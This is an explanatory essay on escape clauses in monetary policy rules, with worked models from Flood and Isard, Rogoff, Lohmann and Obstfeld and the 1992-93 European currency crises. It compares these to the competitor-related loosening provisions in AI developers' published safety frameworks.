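# Escape Clauses in Monetary Policy Rules and in AI Safety Frameworks

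## What is an escape clause, and why add one to a rule?

An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that allows the maker of a rule to set it aside under stated conditions. Much of the theory comes from monetary policy, in which a central bank such as the US Federal Reserve steers interest rates and the supply of money. A central bank might promise low inflation every year but reserve the right to suspend the promise in a war or a banking panic, hoping that the public will still believe it at other times. Economists have modelled this arrangement since the late 1980s. More recently, some companies that develop advanced AI have put a similar provision into their published safety policies, which lets them lower their own requirements if a competitor moves ahead without comparable safeguards.

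Whether an exception spoils a rule depends on what the rule was for.

### The problem that rules solve

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a policymaker with good information and goals that everybody shares gets a worse result by choosing the best action afresh each time than by following a suitable rule. Before that, the general case for binding a central bank looked weak, because a bank with discretion could adopt any good policy that a rule would require. Stanley Fischer's *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* dates the change in thinking to 1977. Milton Friedman had already argued for rules, but on the ground that policymakers know too little about the size and timing of the effects of their policies.

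Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, it makes sense to pay for dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Each government decision was the best available when it was made, yet everyone would have done better if the government had been unable to change its mind, or if a law had banned the houses.

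Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is best to announce but no longer best to carry out once others have relied on it. Commitment means being held to the policy announced earlier, and discretion means choosing again each time. In *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explained their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that the problem does not come from any conflict between the government's aims and those of its citizens.

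Inflation works the same way, since its gains depend on surprise. Workers and employers set wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983) estimated in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that each unexpected percentage point of inflation would take about $10 billion off the real value of the US public debt of 1981.

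Made-up numbers, fitted to Barro and Gordon's formula, illustrate the trap. Suppose each point of surprise inflation brings a benefit of 2, and any inflation, expected or not, causes a loss of half its square. If the public trusts the bank to deliver zero inflation, the bank does best by delivering 2 percent, which brings a benefit of 4 and a loss of 2. The public can work this out, so it expects 2 percent. If the bank then delivered zero, inflation would be two points lower than expected, which is a loss of 4. Delivering 2 percent brings a loss of only 2, so the bank does that, but because nobody is surprised, employment doesn't rise. Economists call this needlessly high average inflation the inflation bias. If the bank had made a promise of zero inflation that it could not break, the loss would have been zero instead of 2.

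A central bank may also keep to its rule without formal commitment, to protect its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's model, a bank that cheats loses its reputation for a while, and the public expects higher inflation in the next period. Fear of this loss can sustain some low-inflation rules, though generally not the ideal one, and it works less well the more heavily the bank discounts the future.

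How much actual inflation the theory explains is harder to say. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, offered it as an explanation for the excessive inflation of their own day. The Academy traces the central bank reforms of the early 1990s to Kydland and Prescott's work, but says only that those reforms "arguably" helped produce the low and stable inflation that followed. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, took the problem seriously but noted that political pressure on central banks does not by itself prove that discretion had raised inflation. More recently, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, put a central bank that cannot commit into a standard modern model and found a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting, though the size of the loss may differ in a real economy.

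### What a rigid rule costs

A rule that fixes inflation at zero whatever happens removes the temptation to inflate, but it also limits the bank's ability to help in a crisis. Suppose an oil embargo cuts output after firms and workers have signed their wage contracts. Letting prices rise for a while would make labour cheaper and keep more people in work, but the rule forbids it.

*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) illustrates this trade-off with numbers. Under its formulas, the rigid rule has an expected loss of 2.0 a year, compared with about 2.2 for discretion. But discretion does better in any year when the shock exceeds about 1.2 standard deviations, which happens in slightly more than one year in five if shocks are normally distributed. A government can therefore be right to adopt the rule and still regret it in some years.

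The obvious way to handle exceptions is to write them into the rule. A contingent rule sets out in advance what the bank will do in each circumstance, such as how much extra money it will supply after an oil shock of a given size. If anyone could write a complete contingent rule, escape clauses would be pointless. Flood and Isard state that where everybody understands the economy and can see every shock, society gains nothing by leaving the bank any freedom and should hold it to the best contingent rule.

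But nobody can write the complete version. Flood and Isard separate recurring events, which a central bank can learn to handle by formula, from rare ones such as wars, commodity-price shocks, market panics and "horizon-expanding inventions". Experts did not fully understand the oil shocks of the 1970s while they were happening. After the stock market crash of October 1987, a year before Flood and Isard wrote, the right direction for policy was clear, but nobody could say with confidence how much money to leave in the system once share prices had settled. Waiting for good enough statistics may also do great damage.

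If a rule had hundreds of branches, and the bank's economists revised it whenever they re-estimated their model, the bank could also easily hide cheating. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules for this reason, "so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy". Haubrich and Ritter compare policy rules with private contracts, whose drafters also stop listing contingencies at some point.

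Flood and Isard proposed that in normal times the bank follow a simple rule that anyone can check. In abnormal times it may override the rule, but it then incurs a penalty (written *c* in the formal models), which discourages it from doing so too often. As penalties, they suggested smaller bonuses for central bankers or lengthy testimony before Congress. They also warned that their argument did not justify announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously, which they thought had sometimes happened. They left the meaning of "abnormal" open. They took it to mean a large and poorly understood shock, but said that other definitions might do as well and urged society to think carefully about the choice.

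Kydland and Prescott's founding paper suggested arrangements that would make rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations", such as a law under which monetary rules set by Congress would take effect only after two years. It also did not say who would declare the emergency.

### Four ways of departing from a rule

Using an escape clause is one of four ways a rule's maker can end up doing something other than what the rule seems to require. People often confuse the four.

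Invoking an escape clause means using an exception the rule already contains. In 2008, for example, the Federal Reserve made emergency loans under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which permits such lending in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

Reinterpreting a rule means keeping its words but reading them differently. The first version of the safety policy at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own. By 2024 the company had replaced those tests. An ambiguous passage could be read as requiring the company to change the policy first, but it went ahead on the reading that didn't require this. The company's admission is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

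Amending a rule means changing its words. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic rewrote a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only insiders working under the control of a state.

Breaking a rule means leaving its text unchanged but not doing what it requires. For example, Anthropic's policy called for a round of model tests every three months, and one round in 2024 finished three days late.

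These cases are small, and all three AI cases rest on Anthropic's own account, but they show what an outsider would see. A developer or bank that invokes an escape clause says openly that the rule still stands and that this is an exception. A reinterpretation may leave no visible trace. An amendment is usually public, but it applies to every later case as well as the one that prompted it. The categories also overlap. After missing the three-month deadline, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may well have been the better rule, but someone who reads only the newer text won't see the breach, and can learn of it only because the company published a review of its own compliance.

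### Safety frameworks for AI

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed the same year, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry, treats these as the main three.

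A typical framework pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer describes in advance and then tests for. Anthropic's March 2025 version, for instance, had one threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have the required safeguards in place. Some protect the model from theft, such as a rule that employees need a colleague's approval to access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Others limit misuse, such as automatic filters that screen user requests and model answers.

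In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original policy included a promise to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Most of these frameworks began as voluntary policies, and their developers can revise them. Anthropic (2026) called its policy "the voluntary framework we use" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, was the ninth version in under three years. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August 2026, after a forthcoming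 model had come close to one of the framework's critical thresholds.

Some US states have begun to legislate on AI safety. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November 2026. Federal measures were still voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of that November that only legislation could ensure compliance across the industry, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

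In economists' terms, a framework that its author can rewrite at will is close to discretion. How close depends on how much a rewrite would hurt the author's reputation, drive away staff, or cause trouble with regulators. Haubrich and Ritter point out that governments, too, can rarely make irreversible promises.

Some frameworks also address the case of a reckless rival. The AI Downside describes a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor ships first, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The usual defence of such a clause appeals to marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already create. On this view, if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a developer that keeps its own safeguards at full strength removes little danger and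 loses customers and influence to the less careful company, so it may loosen its requirements as long as the risk it adds stays small.

A central bank that suspends its rule in a financial panic and an AI developer that relaxes its safeguards in a race with competitors both claim that circumstances have changed enough to excuse them. Are the two escape clauses similar enough that what economists learned about monetary rules applies to AI safety frameworks? And should whoever made the promise decide when the clause applies, or should someone else?

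## How does the model of optimal commitment with an escape clause work?

In the standard model, workers and firms sign wage contracts, then a shock hits the economy, and then the central bank observes the shock and chooses the inflation rate. Because the bank moves last, it can respond to a shock that nobody foresaw when signing the contracts, but it can also create inflation that the people who signed did not expect.

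Two equations are enough to describe the model. The version below follows Flood and Isard but simplifies their setup by assuming that the bank controls inflation exactly and that society cares equally about inflation and output.

### From the loss function to the decision to escape

The first equation describes output:

y = π − πᵉ + z

Here y is output, in percent above or below its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts, and z is the shock. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by one point. If z is −4 and inflation turns out as expected, the economy produces 4 percent less than normal.

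The second equation measures how bad the result is:

loss = π² + (y − k)²

Because the misses are squared, a miss of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1 point. The bank's output goal, k, is overambitious because it lies above the normal level. Flood and Isard trace k to features of the economy that hold output below the level society would like, such as income taxes, unemployment insurance, and unions that bargain for people who already have jobs. If k were zero, the bank would have no reason to surprise anyone.

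Substituting the first equation into the second makes the problem much simpler. The output miss, y − k, equals π − πᵉ + z − k. Now define

A = k + πᵉ − z

so that the miss is π − A, and the loss is π² + (π − A)². In words, A is the inflation rate at which the bank would hit its output goal exactly. It is high when the goal is ambitious, when people already expect a lot of inflation, or when a bad shock has struck.

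If the bank follows a rule of zero inflation, π is 0 and the loss is A².

If the bank instead chooses the inflation rate that minimizes its loss at that moment, it sets the slope of the loss to zero: 2π + 2(π − A) = 0, which gives π = A/2. It accepts some inflation and some shortfall in output, and its loss is (A/2)² + (A/2)² = A²/2.

Leaving the rule therefore saves A² − A²/2, which is A²/2. Suppose that leaving it also costs the bank a fixed amount c. Then the bank leaves the rule when

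A²/2 > c

and otherwise stays with it. The saving grows with the square of A while the cost stays the same. A modest c can therefore keep the bank on the rule through ordinary temptations and still let it go in a disaster.

A depends on πᵉ, which still has to be found. People know how the bank behaves, so the inflation they expect is the average of the inflation it will choose across all possible shocks. The bank's choices depend on expectations, which depend on the bank's choices, so the modeller has to find values at which the two agree. Under pure discretion, the bank always sets π = A/2 and shocks average out to zero, so πᵉ = (k + πᵉ)/2, and therefore πᵉ = k. This is the inflation bias, and it equals the bank's overambition. Afrouzi and colleagues find a similar link in their much richer model, where long-run inflation rises after an unexpected and permanent increase in the labour wedge,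 a measure of the distortions that k stands for.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Let k = 1. In nine years out of ten there is no shock (z = 0). A slump (z = −4) and a boom (z = +4) each occur in one year out of twenty. Using the escape clause adds c = 3 to society's loss.

With the clause in place, suppose that the bank escapes only in the two extreme cases. Inflation is then 0 in quiet years, (5 + πᵉ)/2 in a slump and (−3 + πᵉ)/2 in a boom. Averaging gives πᵉ = 0.05 × (1 + πᵉ), so expected inflation is about 0.05. It remains to check that the bank really would behave this way:

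- In a quiet year A is 1.05, and escaping would save 0.55. That is less than 3, so the bank keeps to the rule.
- In a slump A is 5.05, and escaping saves 12.76, so the bank escapes and sets inflation at about 2.5 percent.
- In a boom A is −2.95, and escaping saves 4.34. The bank escapes here too, and lets prices fall by about 1.5 percent.

The supposition holds, so this is an equilibrium. The table compares it with pure discretion, a rigid zero-inflation rule, and the ideal contingent rule. Under the ideal rule, the bank offsets half of every shock (π = −z/2) and never responds to k, which it could do only if it had some way to bind itself.

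| Arrangement | Expected inflation | Loss, quiet year (probability 0.9) | Loss, slump (0.05) | Loss, boom (0.05) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 + 0.90 + 0.10 = 2.80 |
| Rigid rule | 0.00 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 9.00 | 0.90 + 1.25 + 0.45 = 2.60 |
| Rule with escape clause, c = 3 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 15.76 | 7.34 | 0.997 + 0.788 + 0.367 ≈ 2.15 |
| Ideal contingent rule | 0.00 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 5.00 | 0.90 + 0.65 + 0.25 = 1.80 |

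Discretion is worse than the rigid rule because a bank with discretion loses 2 in each quiet year, compared with 1 under the rule. The rigid rule performs badly in the slump, where its loss is 25.

The clause gets most of the benefit of both, but it makes quiet years slightly worse than under the rigid rule (1.11 against 1.00). People who sign contracts expect 0.05 percent inflation because an emergency might occur. In a quiet year inflation is zero, so output falls a little short. Economists call this a peso problem, in which people allow for a rare event and their forecasts look wrong in the years when it doesn't happen. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, found the same effect in currency pegs, where traders who know that a government may devalue in a crisis expect some devaluation all the time. The effect grows as emergencies become more frequent.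 If extreme shocks hit in three years out of ten instead of one, expected inflation would be about 0.18 percent.

Any c between 0.55 and 4.34 supports the behaviour described above. Below 0.55 the bank would leave the rule even in quiet years, above 4.34 it would keep to the rule in a boom, and above about 13 it would never use the clause. Between 0.55 and 4.34, raising c doesn't change what the bank does and only increases the expected loss. In the example, c is 3 and the bank uses the clause in one year out of ten, which adds 0.30 to the expected loss. Without that addition the loss would be 1.85, close to the ideal 1.80. A lower c reduces this loss, but when c is low the model can have a second, worse equilibrium, which the next section discusses.

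### Flood and Isard's version

Flood and Isard used the model to show that combining a simple rule with overrides that carry a penalty could work better than either a rigid rule or full discretion. The rule can be a fixed number or a formula, as long as anyone can tell afterwards whether the bank followed it.

They worked out the expected loss in general. With equal weights on inflation and output it comes to

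expected loss = 2k²/(1 + q) + q × V(small) + (1 − q) × V(large)/2

where q is the probability that the bank follows the rule, V(small) is the variance of the shocks that it leaves alone, and V(large) is the variance of those that it responds to. The first term is the cost of temptation. It equals 2k² under pure discretion, when q is 0, and falls to k² when the bank always follows the rule. The other two terms are the damage from shocks, which the bank cuts in half whenever it responds. In the example q is 0.9, so the first term is 1.05, the second is zero, and the third is 0.80. They add up to 1.85, which matches the direct calculation before the cost of escaping.

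The formula also shows that the rule lowers inflation even in the years when the bank escapes. Average inflation in those years is k/(1 + q), or 0.53 in the example, compared with 1 under pure discretion. People expect the bank to follow the rule in most years, so they expect less inflation overall, and the bank faces those lower expectations when it does escape.

Flood and Isard proved that the mixture can beat both alternatives, though they did not claim that it always does. In their example, all shocks up to some maximum size U are equally likely, and the mixture does so if k is smaller than U. If k is large compared with the shocks, the rigid rule is better.

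In their case, if k = 1 and U = 4, the best value of q is 0.37, so the bank should set the rule aside in almost two years out of three, a result they did not dwell on. It is hard to call that an escape clause. The worked example looks much more like one because its shocks are either zero or enormous. A rule with rare exceptions is therefore the right design only if the world is mostly calm with occasional disasters. If shocks come in all sizes, the same reasoning leads to something closer to discretion with a mild restraint.

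Their justification for the clause is also awkward, because they want it for events that nobody understands well enough to plan for, but they have to write down how likely those events are to calculate anything. They admit that these two things are "in an uneasy tension". They also say that one could respectably hold that the shocks have no finite variance, in which case none of the expected losses above would exist.

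The article appeared in 1989 in *IMF Staff Papers*, the International Monetary Fund's research journal. In its summary, Flood and Isard stress that arguments against some types of simple rules lose force once the bank may override the rules. The article needed a correction, and in 1990 the journal printed a comment by Susanne Lohmann, an economist who was then also at the IMF, under the heading "A Correction", along with a reply by Flood and Isard. The figures in the example do not depend on the outcome of that exchange, since each follows directly from the two equations.

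Flood and Isard thought that whether the mixture worked in practice would depend on a clear rule, central bankers who share society's preferences, and a suitable penalty. Most countries in the 1980s lacked a clear rule. Central banks announced their money targets as ranges. They let targets drift from one year to the next, switched from one measure of money to another, or set targets for several measures that they couldn't control separately. A legislature can question central bankers, but it can hardly punish them for departing from a rule when nobody can tell whether they did.

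They suspected that society could find the right size for the penalty only by experiment. They also wrote that the penalty should be lighter the more confident society is that the rule steers the economy well. This is puzzling, because a bank most needs to be able to set aside a bad rule.

### Who should bear the cost

If the penalty is a pay cut for the central banker, society as a whole doesn't lose, because the money stays in the public budget. Flood and Isard assumed a penalty of this kind, so 1.85 is the relevant figure in the example. If the penalty harms society, for example through a loss of trust that makes future policy harder, 2.15 is the better figure.

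Obstfeld explains why at least part of the cost has to fall on the policymaker personally. Suppose that leaving the rule hurts everybody by some fixed amount, and that the policymaker cares only about society. He will weigh that harm against the benefit of escaping this time. But when he escapes, people also learn to expect more inflation in every other year, and by the time he decides, those expectations are already built into wage contracts. He therefore ignores this harm and escapes too often. A private cost can correct for this by making him less willing to escape.

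At the best thresholds, the gain from letting the bank escape after slightly smaller shocks equals the loss from the extra expected inflation this causes. The gain comes only in the few borderline cases that the change adds, while the extra expected inflation hurts in all cases.

Obstfeld also points out that the best thresholds are not symmetric, because of k. Since the bank would like higher output even in a quiet year, a bad shock strengthens its existing incentive to inflate, while a good shock must first offset that incentive. With c = 3 and expected inflation of 0.05, a bank in the example would escape after any negative shock larger than about 1.4, but only after positive shocks larger than about 3.5. Flood and Isard's example used the same threshold in both directions. Obstfeld, who was writing about governments that may raise or lower the value of their currency, gives each direction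 its own cost.

### Rogoff's conservative central banker

A different solution keeps discretion but changes who exercises it. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

Suppose the banker puts a weight of w on inflation, while society's weight is 1. She minimizes wπ² + (y − k)², so she sets π = A/(1 + w), and expected inflation is k/w. If she cares three times as much about inflation as society does, people correctly expect a third of the inflation they would expect under ordinary discretion.

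The price is that she reacts too weakly to shocks. In the slump, a banker with society's preferences would use 2 points of extra inflation to cushion the fall in output. The conservative banker uses 1. Her expected loss, measured by society's standards, is 2.11:

- quiet years contribute 1.00
- the slump contributes 0.89
- the boom contributes 0.22

Appointing a central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does can beat both discretion and the rigid rule. Rogoff's main result is that the ideal weight is large but finite. A banker who cared only about inflation would act exactly as the rigid rule does, with the same loss of 2.60. In the example, the best weight is about 2.65, though 3 does almost as well.

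The best weight depends partly on how large the economy's shocks are. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal commitment in an open economy*, found that a central bank should be more independent when productivity shocks vary less and when the natural rate of unemployment is higher. In the example, halving the slump and boom would likewise raise the best weight to about 5.

In the example, the conservative banker does slightly better than the escape clause if c counts as a loss to society (a loss of 2.11 against 2.15). If c is only a transfer, such as a smaller bonus, the clause does much better, with a loss of 1.85. These numbers are made up, so the ranking is weak evidence about real central banks, but it illustrates the tradeoff. A conservative banker makes a small mistake every year, while a clause leaves the rule alone in most years and brings a penalty each time the bank uses it.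 How much of that penalty is wasted depends on its form.

It also isn't obvious how to combine an escape clause with a conservative central banker. Flood and Isard wanted central bankers whose preferences are close to society's, because under their scheme the banker must judge when an emergency is worth the penalty. If the conservative banker with a weight of 3 had the escape clause from the example, she would use it in the slump but not in the boom, and her response to the slump would be too small.

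### Lohmann's override

Susanne Lohmann (1992) found a way to combine them. In her model the government appoints a conservative central banker to set policy, but keeps the power to override her decision at a cost c. The banker knows this when she sets policy.

To see what she does, it helps to rewrite society's loss. For any inflation rate π,

π² + (π − A)² = A²/2 + 2(π − A/2)²

The first part is the loss that remains even under the best possible policy after the shock. The second part is the extra loss when inflation differs from the government's preferred rate, A/2. Overriding the banker removes the second part but adds a loss of c. The government therefore overrides her only if 2(π − A/2)² is greater than c, which means her inflation rate is more than √(c/2) from its preferred rate. With c = 3, that is about 1.22 points.

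After a small shock, the central banker's preferred policy is close enough to the government's that the government would lose more than it gained by overriding her, so she sets the policy she prefers.

When A passes about 4.9 (with w = 3), the government would override the central banker if she insisted on her own choice. It would set inflation at A/2, which is further from what she wants than any compromise would be. So she moves towards the government's preferred rate until the government is just indifferent between accepting her policy and incurring c to replace it. She stops there because going further would take her away from her own goal, and the government no longer has a reason to override her.

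The table follows her decision as conditions get worse, with c = 3 and w = 3.

| A | Inflation the government wants (A/2) | Inflation the banker wants (A/4) | Government's extra loss if she gets her way | Inflation she sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.13 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.78 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 18.00 | 4.78 |

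For small shocks she raises inflation by a quarter of a point for each point of A. Once A exceeds 4.9, she raises it by half a point for each further point, as the government would, but keeps it 1.22 points below the government's preferred rate. The same happens in reverse in a large boom. Her response is continuous, so inflation doesn't jump at the threshold. In Flood and Isard's model, inflation is zero just below the threshold and jumps to A/2 just above it.

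In equilibrium the government never overrides the central banker, but its power to do so changes what she does. An observer who judged the escape clause by counting overrides would find none and might conclude that it was useless.

Lohmann's model includes the other arrangements as special cases. If c is zero, the government overrides every decision it dislikes, which amounts to discretion. If c is so high that the government never overrides, the model reduces to Rogoff's banker. An intermediate c can produce a lower expected loss than either. With the shocks from the worked example and w = 3, the expected loss is 2.80 when c is 0, 2.05 when c is 1, 2.10 when c is 3, and 2.11 when c is too high for the government ever to override.

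A banker who cares only about inflation would hold it at zero for ever if she could. Under the threat of an override with a cost c of 3, she gives way after exactly the same shocks that would trigger the escape clause. The expected loss is 2.15, the same as for the escape clause with its cost included, even though c is never incurred. This is because she gives way only until the harm from her remaining refusal equals c, so society bears that amount through worse policy.

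### Who sees the shock, and who sets the cost

These models all give some party an advantage in information, and all of them let somebody fix the terms before the shock arrives.

| Model | Who can react to the shock | What society settles in advance | Who pays for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood and Isard | The central bank | A simple rule and the penalty c | The bank |
| Rogoff | The banker | How much the banker dislikes inflation | Nobody, as there is no clause |
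| Lohmann | The banker, then the government | The banker's preferences and c | The government, if it overrides |
| Obstfeld | The policymaker | A cost for each direction of change | The policymaker personally |

In Flood and Isard's scheme, the public only has to check whether the bank followed the rule, which is much easier than checking whether an emergency was real. The bank judges for itself whether there is an emergency, and it faces the same penalty for breaking the rule whether or not its judgment was honest. The penalty keeps the bank honest because it outweighs the benefit of breaking the rule in a quiet year.

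Obstfeld contrasts this with a clause with a fixed trigger, under which the policymaker must keep the rule for shocks within a certain range and may do as he likes outside it. Someone must be able to measure the shock and enforce the boundary. Obstfeld asks how society could enforce it if policymakers can't bind themselves. If they could, he adds, there would be better rules to bind them to. He uses the fixed trigger only as a benchmark for clauses that policymakers invoke at their own discretion and at a personal loss.

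All the models with an escape clause assume that the cost of using it, c, stays fixed once set. This is a strong assumption in Lohmann's model, because the government that sets c is also the one that would later bear it. If the government could reduce c after a shock, it would do so whenever it wanted to override the banker, and the banker would know this from the start. The arrangement would then be no better than discretion. The clause therefore still requires commitment, but to the cost of exceptions rather than to inflation in every year. That promise may be easier to keep if the cost is written into a statute or depends on the reactions of voters and markets.

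Some later work drops the penalty altogether. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) study a central bank that knows something about the economy that the public can't observe. They find that society can get the best available result by legislating a cap on inflation and leaving the bank free below it, with no escape clause. The worse the time-inconsistency problem is, the less freedom the bank should have, and if the problem is severe enough it should have none. A bank with a cap may react to ordinary news but can't exceed the cap however bad things get, while a bank with an escape clause must ignore ordinary news but may do whatever it likes in a disaster.

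All these models also treat each year as separate, so using the clause today doesn't affect anyone's trust tomorrow beyond what people had already allowed for. Haubrich and Ritter call Flood and Isard's and Lohmann's models "static" for the related reason that the choice between rules and discretion happens once, at the beginning. In Haubrich and Ritter's own model, a government that has not yet adopted a rule can still do so next year, and it sees this year's shock before deciding.

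Haubrich and Ritter choose numbers for which a permanent rule is better than permanent discretion on average, and even after every individual shock if the choice is permanent. Yet a government that can wait puts off adopting the rule in about 30 percent of years, when the shock is larger than about 1.02 percent of output, because it does better to keep its discretion in a bad year and commit later. The delay is usually short, with only about one chance in 400 that the government would still be waiting after five years. If the variance of the shocks is ten percent higher, waiting becomes more attractive and the government adopts the rule in only 65 percent of years. The option to wait also makes a government that already follows a rule reluctant to abandon it, so two countries facing identical conditions may reasonably have different policies because they started with different ones.

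## When does an escape clause undermine the rule?

In the worked example, a cost of c = 3 kept the bank on its rule in quiet years and let it leave in a slump or a boom. Halving the cost to c = 1.5 gives the model two possible outcomes. In the first, people expect the bank to keep to its rule in quiet years. Leaving in a quiet year would then reduce its loss by only 0.55, so it stays, and the expected loss falls from 2.15 with c = 3 to 2.00. In the second, everyone expects the bank to leave the rule every year, and it does.

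### Expectations that bring on the escape

The table shows both equilibria. In each of them people's expectations turn out to be right on average.

| With c = 1.5 | People expect rare escapes | People expect escapes every year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Saving from escape, quiet year | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| Saving from escape, slump | 12.76 | 18.00 |
| Saving from escape, boom | 4.34 | 2.00 |
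| How often the bank escapes | One year in ten | Every year |
| Expected loss, including c | 2.00 | 4.30 |

Suppose workers and firms expect 1 percent inflation and write it into their contracts, and a quiet year follows. If the bank keeps inflation at zero, real wages are 1 percent too high, output falls 1 percent below normal, and the bank misses its output goal by 2 points, for a loss of 4. If it leaves the rule and sets inflation at 1 percent, its loss is 2, plus 1.5 for using the clause. The total of 3.5 is smaller, so the bank leaves the rule. Inflation is then 1 percent, as workers and firms expected, and they write it into next year's contracts again.

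No one has made a mistake, and no one can escape this outcome by acting alone. A union that trusted the rule and asked for no markup would end up with lower real wages. In quiet years, the bank keeps to its rule if expected inflation is below about 0.73 percent and breaks it if expected inflation is higher.

The second equilibrium is worse than a rigid rule with no escape clause, which would have produced a loss of 2.60. The bank acts as it would under pure discretion, where the loss is 2.80, and also incurs the cost of 1.5 every year. If c is a fine that stays in the public budget, society loses only 2.80, but this is no better than having no rule.

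Raising c above about 2.2 removes the bad equilibrium. Leaving the rule in quiet years is then no longer worthwhile, even if people expect it, so those expectations can't sustain themselves. Choosing c = 3 instead of 1.5 raises the expected loss by 0.15 in the good equilibrium, whereas falling into the bad one adds 2.30. The higher c is therefore better if the chance of falling into the bad equilibrium is more than about one in fifteen, though the model doesn't determine that chance.

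Angeletos (2004), in *Commitment, Coordination, and Expectation Traps*, finds the same pattern when shocks of every size up to a maximum are equally likely. Only the bad equilibrium exists if the cost of escaping is low, only the good one if it is high, and both if it is in between. He calls the bad one an expectations trap.

The result comes from Obstfeld, whose policymaker holds an exchange rate fixed but may devalue at a personal cost. Devaluation raises prices at home, so it does the work that inflation does in the example. He measures the loss under each arrangement by asking how much larger the typical shock would have to be, under an ideal commitment, to do the same harm. In one of his examples the policymaker offsets three quarters of any gap in employment, and the cost of devaluing is set exactly where society would want it. The same cost supports three equilibria:

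- Markets expect the currency to lose 0.39 percent per period, and the government devalues about 13 percent of the time. The loss is equivalent to shocks 87 percent larger.
- Markets expect 3.0 percent, and the loss is equivalent to shocks 240 percent larger.
- Markets expect 4.4 percent, the government almost always devalues, and the loss is equivalent to shocks 329 percent larger.

A peg that could never change would score 100 percent, slightly worse than the best equilibrium and far better than the other two.

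A tougher policymaker does not necessarily avoid the trap. When Obstfeld instead lets the policymaker offset nine tenths of the gap, with the same temptation to devalue, there is only one bad equilibrium, and it is much closer to the peg (265 percent against 216). He finds a single equilibrium in the example that combines a mild temptation with a policymaker who offsets only half of the gap. He thinks penalties that vary with the size of the devaluation would help only if their designers knew the economy in far more detail than anyone does.

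### The European crises of 1992 and 1993

Obstfeld first circulated this argument in January 1991, with the European Monetary System in mind. Its members kept their currencies within narrow bands against one another, but they could agree to change the central rates, and did so repeatedly until 1987. These realignments were the escape clause, and political embarrassment discouraged governments from using it. He thought Italy already looked like a country in a bad equilibrium. It had not devalued, yet in 1989 its unemployment rate was 12.0 percent, against a European Community average of 9.6, and its three-month interest rates were 12.7 percent, against 7.1 in Germany. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt gave investors another reason to doubt it.

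The crisis came twenty months later. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, was keeping interest rates high to contain inflation after reunification, and countries whose currencies were tied to the mark had to keep theirs high during a slowdown. On 16 September 1992, as traders sold pounds heavily, the British government raised its main interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15. By that evening it had left the exchange-rate mechanism, and Italy followed. The next summer traders attacked the French franc. On 2 August 1993 the member governments widened the bands for most currencies from 2.25 to 15 percent on either side.

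If traders expect a devaluation, they demand a higher interest rate to hold the currency. Higher rates hurt borrowers and employment, so the government gains more from devaluing, which makes the traders' expectation more reasonable. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, shows how high unemployment can make such a self-fulfilling crisis possible. Velasco (1996), in *When are Fixed Exchange Rates Really Fixed?*, gets a similar result with government debt. When debt is low, there is an equilibrium without devaluation. In a middle range of debt, the government devalues only if traders attack.

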